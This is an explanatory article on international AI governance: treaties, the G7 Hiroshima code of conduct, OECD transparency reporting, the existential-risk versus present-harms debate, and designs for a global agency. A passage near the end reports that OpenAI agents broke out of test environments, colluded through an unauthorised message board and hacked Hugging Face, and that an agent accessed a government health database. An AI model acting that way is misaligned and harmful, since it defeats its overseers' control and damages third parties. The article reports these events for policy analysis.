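# International governance of AI: codes of conduct, treaties and proposed agencies

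## What international bodies can do about AI

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules and organisations through which states try to influence how companies and governments beyond their own borders develop and use AI. Calls for a global AI agency became prominent in spring 2023. By December 2026, governments had produced voluntary codes, held a series of summits, set up a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN) and negotiated a human rights treaty that had not yet taken effect. Proposals go much further, up to inspecting data centres and halting the building of certain systems worldwide. Nearly all of them are modelled on an existing organisation in another field, such as nuclear energy, climate science, aviation, finance or physics.

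### Why AI raises an international question

The usual argument for international governance of AI starts from harm that crosses borders. People in one country can use a model trained by a company in another, and misuse or an accident may harm people in a third. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, give the examples of drug-discovery software that can also reinvent dangerous chemicals and AI tools that help to write malicious code. A government could regulate every developer in its own country and still leave its citizens exposed to what developers elsewhere release.

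Competition between states makes this harder to fix. A government that requires costly safety tests from its companies bears the whole cost, shares the benefit with everyone else, and may give a business or military advantage to a rival that requires none. Ho and colleagues point out that opponents of regulation were already using this argument in 2023. An agreement would let states act together, so that none bears the cost alone, but competition would still give each a reason to cheat and to suspect the others of cheating.

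A handful of companies in the United States and China build the most capable models, and a few countries hold most of the cloud-computing industry and the supply chain for AI chips. Having so few important parties makes a deal simpler in principle, but rules without the United States and China would leave out much of what they are meant to govern. The United States has been openly hostile to some of these rules. In September 2025 it told the UN Security Council that centralised control and global governance of AI would stifle innovation and help authoritarian governments (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

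There are reasons for international governance of AI besides its dangers. Many societies lack the computing power, internet access or trained staff to benefit from AI, and private developers may have little commercial reason to serve their languages or needs. Conflicting national rules could also slow trade in AI products.

International governance of AI may not need a new organisation. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review by Maas and Villalobos (2023) for the Institute for Law & AI, lists several alternatives. A large market such as the European Union (EU) can influence AI abroad by regulating at home, because foreign companies adapt to its rules. States can apply existing international law, including human rights law and the laws of war. Existing agencies can extend their work to AI. Maas and Villalobos concentrate on new bodies, but they warn that people who propose them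 often underestimate how strongly states now prefer to extend existing arrangements.

Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model that counts as frontier this year may be outdated and widely available the next. People who want a firmer measure often turn to compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, which they count in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP). For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in a 100-day training run. A compute threshold is a total of this sort above which a rule applies. Such thresholds are attractive because large training runs need large data centres, which outsiders have some chance of finding. However, a fixed threshold becomes less effective over time. Ho and colleagues cite estimates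 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and part from better algorithms, which let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations and so stay below a threshold they would once have exceeded.

### How an international rule comes about

A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that ratify it. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document titled "agreement", "convention" or "protocol" can be a treaty, as long as the parties meant to create legal rights and duties.

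States negotiate a treaty's text, adopt it to settle the wording, and then sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state, but it expresses willingness to proceed and obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A state consents to be bound by ratifying, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Even states that have ratified are not bound until the treaty enters into force, which for treaties among many states usually requires a fixed number of ratifications, sometimes from a particular group of states. A state may also attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a certain provision, unless the treaty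 forbids this.

The AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed in June 2026. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, according to the Wikipedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl, lists only the EU as having ratified in its October 2026 version. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed the convention but are not bound by it.

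Soft law avoids most of these steps. The term covers international commitments that are not legally binding, such as declarations, principles and codes. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, on environment and development, governments set out shared aims without taking on legal obligations. A code of conduct is a more practical kind of soft law that lists practices companies or states say they will follow. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, has issued one for AI developers. Governments can agree on such texts quickly and without asking their parliaments. Agreement does not guarantee that anyone will act on them, but soft law sometimes has an effect. Maas and Villalobos mention the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of food standards that is internationally recognised even though nobody can enforce it. They also see the United States moving away from treaties and towards non-binding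 agreements, so soft law may be the only option for some purposes.

Many treaties create a treaty body, which is a committee, conference or secretariat that oversees how states carry out that one treaty. For example, the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention helps states apply the convention's ban. A standing agency is a permanent organisation with its own staff, budget and mandate. AI proposals most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States normally found an agency by treaty, so creating one requires the same signature and ratification. Informal clubs like the G7 need no founding treaty, and loose arrangements sometimes become formal organisations over time, as when the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade pact, gradually turned into the World Trade Organization.

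### Seven functions and four model institutions

Maas and Villalobos sort 49 proposals for AI bodies by the job that each body would do, and arrive at seven functions.

Building scientific consensus means gathering experts to establish the state of knowledge, while leaving decisions to governments. Building political consensus means giving governments a forum in which to bargain and agree on norms. In policy coordination, a body writes more detailed common standards, helps states put them into national law, and sometimes certifies that a country or an industry meets them. Enforcement relies on stronger tools, including bans, licences, export controls and verification, in which an outside party checks that a commitment is kept. Emergency response covers early warning, coordination after an incident, and steps to keep an accident from growing into a conflict. Joint research pools money and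 talent for one scientific goal. Benefit sharing brings a technology to countries that could not otherwise obtain it.

Ho and colleagues had earlier grouped a similar set of functions into four idealised institutions, and they are frank about the doubts over each.

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" proposes a Commission on Frontier AI that would convene experts to assess opportunities and risks. According to the paper, this aim is worthwhile in most circumstances, but a body with broad political representation would probably be unable to reach consensus on a subject with so little settled research.

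An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. The lightest form of monitoring is self-reporting, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A more demanding form has outsiders review each country's regulation, as in aviation. The most intrusive would send inspectors into large data centres. States are harder to persuade to accept more intrusive monitoring. International standard-setting also tends to be slow, which is a problem because AI develops quickly.

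The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that acquires or develops advanced AI systems and distributes them to countries the market serves poorly. Access may not help a country that lacks the schools, networks and businesses to use the systems. Ho and colleagues are also unsure that money spent on the Collaborative would do more good than money spent on other development work.

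Finally, an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers the compute and model access they need to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. But companies may refuse to share their most valuable models, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the places where the riskiest systems are developed.

For each function, the table gives a usual precedent, the closest of the four institutions, and an AI case. Some of the AI cases are only proposals.

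| Function | Usual precedent | Model in Ho and colleagues | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI | UN scientific panel on AI |
| Political consensus | G7, G20, conferences of treaty parties | None | G7 code of conduct |
| Policy coordination | International Civil Aviation Organization; Financial Action Task Force (money laundering) | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Council of Europe convention; certification of national regulators |
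| Enforcement | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in its monitoring role | Inspection agency for AI; treaties limiting development |
| Emergency response | Financial Stability Board | None | US–China incident channel |
| Joint research | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project | Joint AI laboratory |
| Sharing of benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative | China's World AI Cooperation Organization |

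The last organisation is the loosest match. According to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, China describes the organisation's purpose as international cooperation and global governance, which could cover several of the seven functions.

Existing international bodies often combine functions, which can be why they work. The IAEA both inspects nuclear programmes and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Ho and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI, in which states accept stricter rules in exchange for access to advanced systems. But the same general-purpose system may be useful for both medicine and weapons, so an organisation that provides access could also spread the danger its rules are meant to contain. A narrower system would be safer to share, but it would give a reluctant government less reason to join.

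Maas and Villalobos found that most proposals for international AI institutions are vague about the attributes an institution would need to deliver the benefits of AI and curb its risks. For example, the phrase "an IAEA for AI" names a precedent but does not specify what inspectors would examine, who would give them access, or what would happen if they found a violation.

### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

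Bruun and colleagues trace the summits and the UN decision among these events.

- April–May 2023: Researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, OpenAI's leaders, and the Elders, a group of former world leaders, call for an international AI body.
- November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, AI companies make commitments on managing severe risks from frontier models.
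- September 2024: The Council of Europe's AI convention opens for signature.
- February 2025: Sixty-two states sign the declaration of the Paris summit; the United Kingdom and the United States do not.
- July 2025: China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025).
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly sets the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
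- May 2026: The EU ratifies the Council of Europe's convention.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish China's proposed organisation, with its seat in Shanghai.
- September 2026: China and the United States agree on a channel for AI incidents and plan talks for November, as Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported.

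## Existential risk or present harms as the reason for global rules

Supporters of international rules for AI disagree about what the rules should prevent. Some are mainly concerned with existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others point to present harms, such as discrimination, surveillance, fraud, abusive imagery and damage to users' mental health. Many governments worry instead that their countries will miss out on the technology. These concerns sometimes support the same measure, but they tend to lead to institutions with different members and powers.

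### The statements of 2023

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. More than 2,000 people, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed it within three days.

Four researchers who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on language models, replied to the letter on 31 March. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media. But they objected that it addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, and they called its talk of powerful digital minds "fearmongering and AI hype".

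On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement whose signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, professors at Chinese universities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement proposes no policy, but in the accompanying *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the world to put as much effort into reducing AI risks as it had into reducing the risk of nuclear war. The release also describes action on AI's existing harms as crucial, so signatories did not have to choose between the two concerns.

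In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" presented existential risk and present harms as competing concerns.

### A harm with no second attempt

Regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators look for the cause and aviation authorities change the rules. This method fails if humanity cannot recover from the first serious accident, which is the main argument for treating existential risk as a special case.

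The philosopher Huw Price developed the argument in answer to *Nature*. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it must be before people may ignore it. Who carries the burden of proof depends on which mistake would do more harm. Emergency doctors treat many patients who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Wrongly dismissing a danger to everyone alive is about as harmful as a mistake can be, so Price places the burden on those who would dismiss it.

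Price offers commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Estimates of the actual risk are far higher. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be 500 times the aviation figure.

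The 5 per cent estimate is the weak point because it rests only on the judgement of people who work in the field, with no record of past cases to support it. Price replies that decision-makers often have to rely on such judgements, citing the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than one launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the real figure at around one in 100. The case supports listening to engineers, but it also shows that informed estimates can differ widely, even for a machine that had already flown.

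Another objection is that the rule would let anyone block any technology by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry when the probability of catastrophe is tiny, but answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are not tiny.

The argument gives governments good reason to take existential risk seriously, but it does not establish which institution they should build. The low bar for investigating a danger should not apply to every proposed remedy, because an agency with the power to stop AI development could itself do serious damage, for example by entrenching the few states and companies that already lead. The argument also does not imply that present harms should wait, and Price wants the same community to work on both.

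### Fear and inspection

The comparison with nuclear weapons also supports a political argument. Rival states guard their most valuable technology, and supposedly only extreme danger has ever persuaded them to let outsiders inspect it. If so, a campaign about extinction might persuade the United States or China to allow inspections of its data centres, but a campaign about biased software never would.

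The early history of arms control suggests that fear alone was not enough to produce an agreement. The Baruch Plan for international control of atomic weapons failed in 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) contrasts it with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. By then, a group of technical and social scientists had agreed on specific policy goals and built links to policymakers and Soviet scientists. Governments knew about the danger in both periods, but by 1972 they also had a concrete proposal and people on each side who could explain it.

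States have also accepted outside scrutiny to address much smaller dangers. In *AI Global Governance*, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) assessed 17 existing or proposed international mechanisms for their effects on human rights. These included the Financial Action Task Force, which evaluates how countries combat money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board, whose members agree to periodic peer reviews. However, reviewing a country's banking rules is much less intrusive than entering a military rival's most sensitive facilities. A narrower claim therefore seems reasonable, that intrusive inspection between rivals probably requires fear of catastrophe as well as a good deal of technical and diplomatic preparation.

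### The case for starting with present harms

Gebru and colleagues named three ongoing harms: companies exploit workers and take data on a huge scale to build their products; synthetic media reproduces oppression and pollutes public information; and a few people are gaining power, which worsens inequality. They argued that these harms result from what people and companies decide to do, and that talk of AI as an independent mind hides who is responsible. They wanted regulation to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their systems produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering model outputs.

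Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, made a similar case that May, noting that experts had warned of AI's existing risks for many years. The great advantage of this position is that it doesn't depend on a forecast. People have already been harmed, and a regulator can usually identify the company responsible and something it should change. The evidence has also grown. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter users in its first report, in July 2026.

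No national law can fully protect a country from extinction caused by AI. It is less clear why present harms require global rules, since a government can ban a biased hiring tool without asking any other government. For these harms, international rules help most when the developer, the workers and the victims are in different countries, or when a small country has too little market power to make a foreign company comply.

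The *Nature* editorial also suggested, in passages Price quotes, that the image of an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. The claim about investment is plausible, since a product that might overpower humanity must be very capable. The claim about regulation is harder to accept, because people who fear extinction have asked for pauses, outside testing and inspections, which would affect the leading companies first. Still, established companies may gain from this framing in other ways. Signing a statement about future danger places no burden on them, whereas disclosing training data would have burdened them immediately. Expensive safety rules can also keep out smaller competitors. These incentives are reasons to examine companies' proposals closely, but they are not evidence about the size of the danger.

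### Countries that want the technology

For many governments, both sides of the 2023 debate left out the main problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the dispute over utopia and doom nor the focus on immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to the global South. It also asks whose livelihoods people have in mind when they rank extinction as the top risk.

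*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the UN General Assembly in September 2026, where leaders repeatedly expressed this concern. The prime ministers of Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo each warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide. Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's statement, said: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." South Africa's foreign minister linked the minerals Africa supplies to its claim to a role in writing the rules.

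Some of these governments are open to regulation. Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules, and Türkiye called for a UN convention. But a treaty that restricts frontier AI offers little to a country that has none unless it also brings computing power, training or a vote.

### Testing whether talk of extinction diverts attention

The most testable claim in the dispute is that warnings about extinction distract people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

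One group read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

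The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause such outcomes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the diversion claim were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of present harms. The table gives the differences from the control group. The adjusted p-value allows for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

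| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

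Of the seven estimates, only the fall in perceived impact in the second study suggests diversion. It narrowly missed statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. In that study, participants in every group rated present harms as more likely than existential ones and AI as more capable of causing them.

This is good evidence against a simple psychological version of the claim, at least for American and British online survey participants who read five headlines once. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate two dangers highly, but a ministry that assigns its few AI specialists to one problem cannot assign them to another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the experiments do not settle how institutions set agendas, spend money and direct regulators' attention. It also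 cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

Evidence on whether talk of extinction distracts governments from present harms is mixed. Canales and colleagues found that the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, created around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit, had made no explicit commitment to use effects on human rights as a benchmark. They feared that it would rely too heavily on safety and security concerns, and noted that few civil society groups gained access to the summit. But Tanner and colleagues report that when the G7's leaders met in June 2026, they committed to measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material and to age-appropriate chatbots. Neither example shows what the same governments would have done if nobody had talked about extinction. To find out, researchers would have to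 follow budgets, staff and meeting agendas over several years.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Stix and Maas suggested a way around the dispute two years before it became prominent. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people settle on a practical measure while still disagreeing about why it is right. This makes sense when the disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. According to Stix and Maas, such agreements made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

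Proposed areas for agreement on AI include limits on military uses, policies against AI-generated disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. People may support the same measure for different reasons. For example, one supporter of publication norms may be worried about fraud against vulnerable people, and another about a future system that escapes control.

Stix and Maas admit that such an agreement has three weaknesses. It may break down when AI changes and the parties discover that they wanted different things. A quick compromise may cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on vague principles, such as "responsible AI", which hide the disagreement and change nothing. To avoid this last problem, Stix and Maas advise keeping agreements close to specific, actionable measures. The approach probably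 suits a single rule, such as a duty to test models before release, better than it suits founding an agency, because an agency's charter has to state its purpose.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions whether existential risk and present harms are separate concerns. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. In her main scenario, years of manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have eroded trust by the time an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, disinformation turns fear into unrest, and governments are too weak and divided to respond together. *Current and Near-Term AI as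 a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had made the related argument that existing AI can worsen other existential risks.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to track, which she considers a reason to build better monitoring. Her scenario shows how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is, and she leaves testing the idea in simulations to later work. People who campaign against present harms may also be uneasy with the argument, because they regard a wrongful arrest or an abusive image as reason enough to act, whether or not it contributes to a catastrophe.

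### One agency, two mandates

Suppose states set up a permanent AI agency, and two cases reach it in its first year. In one, a company is about to train the most capable model yet in an American data centre. In the other, a welfare office in a small country is using an older, cheaper model that wrongly rejects disabled applicants.

An agency founded to prevent extinction would send inspectors to the data centre and leave the welfare office to national courts. It could work with few members. The UN panel, cited by Tanner and colleagues, reports that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, so these two countries would bring about nine-tenths of it under the agency's rules. An agency founded to reduce present harms would take up the welfare case and might ignore the data centre until the company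 released its model. It would need almost every state as a member because people use AI everywhere.

| | Founded to prevent extinction | Founded to reduce present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States with large data centres or chip industries, above all the United States and China | Nearly all states, with a formal role for affected groups |
| Scope | A few frontier models, probably those above a compute threshold | Many uses, including those of older and cheaper models |
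| Powers | Inspect data centres, halt training, coordinate an emergency response | Review national laws, hear complaints, require disclosure |
| Nearest precedent | IAEA | UN human rights committees |

Canales and colleagues point out problems with both precedents. Nuclear powers and rich countries dominate the IAEA's board, and civil society has little oversight of the agency. The UN committees that monitor the main human rights treaties are more open and examine complaints from individuals, but they have a backlog of cases and depend on dialogue with states that often do not comply.

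Kasirzadeh would combine the two designs. A central body would oversee advanced AI, and a network of regulators would monitor particular sectors and share data about emerging problems. This fits her theory, but states would still have to decide which part to fund first. A government mainly concerned with access might prefer to spend the money on a third design, a fund for computing power and training.

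### The dispute in 2026

While preparing the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, the UN asked governments and other groups for their priorities. Tanner and colleagues report that the consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The option behind the second result, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", can cover anything from a biased algorithm to human extinction, so choosing it does not imply support for the existential framing. Respondents could select up to four themes from a list, as the submission by the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, shows. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of campaigners, explained its choice of this option in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) by citing rapidly growing evidence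 of harm from AI. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asked for "red lines" against uses of AI that endanger human rights, democracy or the well-being of society. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of vague agreement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has used both framings. Opening the Geneva meeting, he named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September he listed runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". Inequality is not usually considered an extinction threat, so he was evidently using "existential" more loosely than Price or Kasirzadeh.

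In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that concern about existential risk was an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. A year later he was still arguing against global governance. At home, however, the administration has treated the most capable models as a security matter. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to such models up to 30 days before release, according to Tanner and colleagues.

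Events in the summer of 2026 made it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical. In July a large group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the incident in September. On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The same day, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

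The break-in is strong evidence that real AI systems can act together against their developers' intentions. It is not evidence that such systems could cause extinction, since the damage was limited and people were able to investigate and respond. If smaller failures like this one reliably come before larger ones, regulators can learn from them, which weakens the argument that trial and error is useless. But regulators cannot count on such warnings, because a more capable system might fail in a different way or avoid detection.

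The incident was also a present harm, with an identifiable victim and a company that had decided how to run the test, so Gebru and colleagues' demand that builders answer for what their systems do applies to it. People worried about extinction and people worried about corporate accountability could both conclude from it that independent testing and compulsory incident reporting are needed.

On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. It also asked states to explore creating an international institution. Norway counted 22 leaders as supporters at the launch, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Two days later, Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council that his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

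## The G7 code of conduct and company safety pledges

Governments wrote rules for AI companies while the dispute over existential risk and present harms continued. At a summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, the G7 began work on a common approach to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. On 30 October its leaders welcomed the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code covers biological weapons and self-replicating models as well as discrimination and disinformation, so people on both sides of the dispute could support it. But the G7 left many points vague, which is the weakness Stix and Maas had warned of in agreements of this kind.

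### What the Hiroshima code asks of developers

In the statement that welcomed the code, G7 leaders credited their ministers, including those for digital affairs and technology, with the preparatory work. The text builds on AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019. It lists eleven actions for developers:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development, including through independent testing.
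2. Look for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and researchers.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for managing risk.
6. Secure models, data and servers against outsiders and disloyal staff.
7. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content, where technically feasible.
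8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to safety, security and society.
9. Give priority to AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help to develop and adopt international technical standards.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code describes some of these actions in detail. Under the first, developers should test a system at several points before release and consider seven kinds of risk, from help with making weapons to chain reactions that could affect an entire city. Under the sixth, they should store model weights securely and give few people access to them. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's controls.

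The code has gaps that make it hard for a developer to tell whether it has done enough. It applies to "the most advanced" systems, but the G7 gave no compute threshold or other test for identifying them. Under the code, developers should consider the seven risks "as appropriate". They should not release systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights, but the code does not require anyone to decide in advance how large a risk is substantial. It sets no deadlines, and each government may apply it in its own way.

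The code also has no signatories. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) notes that the companies that made a later pledge in Seoul had not explicitly endorsed the code. The G7 presented the code as guidance for use while governments worked on more lasting regulation, and promised to develop ways to monitor the code.

### Reporting to the OECD

In March 2024, G7 ministers repeated the promise on monitoring in their Trento Declaration, and the G7 then asked the OECD to design a monitoring system. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD opened the final version to all eligible organisations at the Paris summit in February 2025.

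An organisation may file a report if it develops or deploys advanced AI and is based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI principles. It reports by filling in a questionnaire, which originally had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The sections covered risk assessment, security, transparency, internal governance, labelling of AI content, safety research and benefits to society. The organisation chooses whether to describe one model or the whole company, and how much detail to give. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name and invites it to update them every year.

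The OECD says that it does not review or verify submissions before publishing them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had filed in both years, and about two-thirds of the organisations that reported in 2025 had reported again. The list did not include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer, but a Korean preparatory school was on it, as was RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had produced none in 2025. Governments can evidently recruit participants when they try, though not necessarily the developers whose models carry the greatest risk.

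Bogen and colleagues read the first 24 reports, received 110 responses to a survey and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described tests of their models but rarely gave results, such as error rates. Some large developers, which face the most public scrutiny, gave less detail than smaller ones and linked to their own policy documents instead. Reports lacked detail partly because many items on the reporting questionnaire required organisations to say whether they did something, but not how.

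The OECD (2025) was more positive about the first round, concluding from the organisations' own accounts that many were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* provides better evidence of a benefit. In it, several participants said that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. The same participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. But without a way to compare reports, careful companies gain little over careless ones by reporting. Bogen and colleagues suspect that this weakens the incentive to take part.

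On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the framework. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or deploy other people's systems. It is also simpler for small businesses to complete and covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. More than 50 organisations pledged to use it, including Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI, but neither had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November.

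Although the update made reports easier to write, *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified, and notes that version 2.0 does not ask which risks a company faces. The paper's search of public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 AI risks suggests that companies will not always volunteer this information. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system acts against human intentions or values. The sample excluded unlisted developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which often write about misalignment. Even so, a company could answer questions about its risk management at length without mentioning the dangers that experts consider most severe.

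G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process in the texts they issued at Évian in June 2026, weeks after the relaunch. The OECD can continue the work without them, but companies that have ignored the framework now have less reason to expect political pressure.

### The Seoul promise to stop

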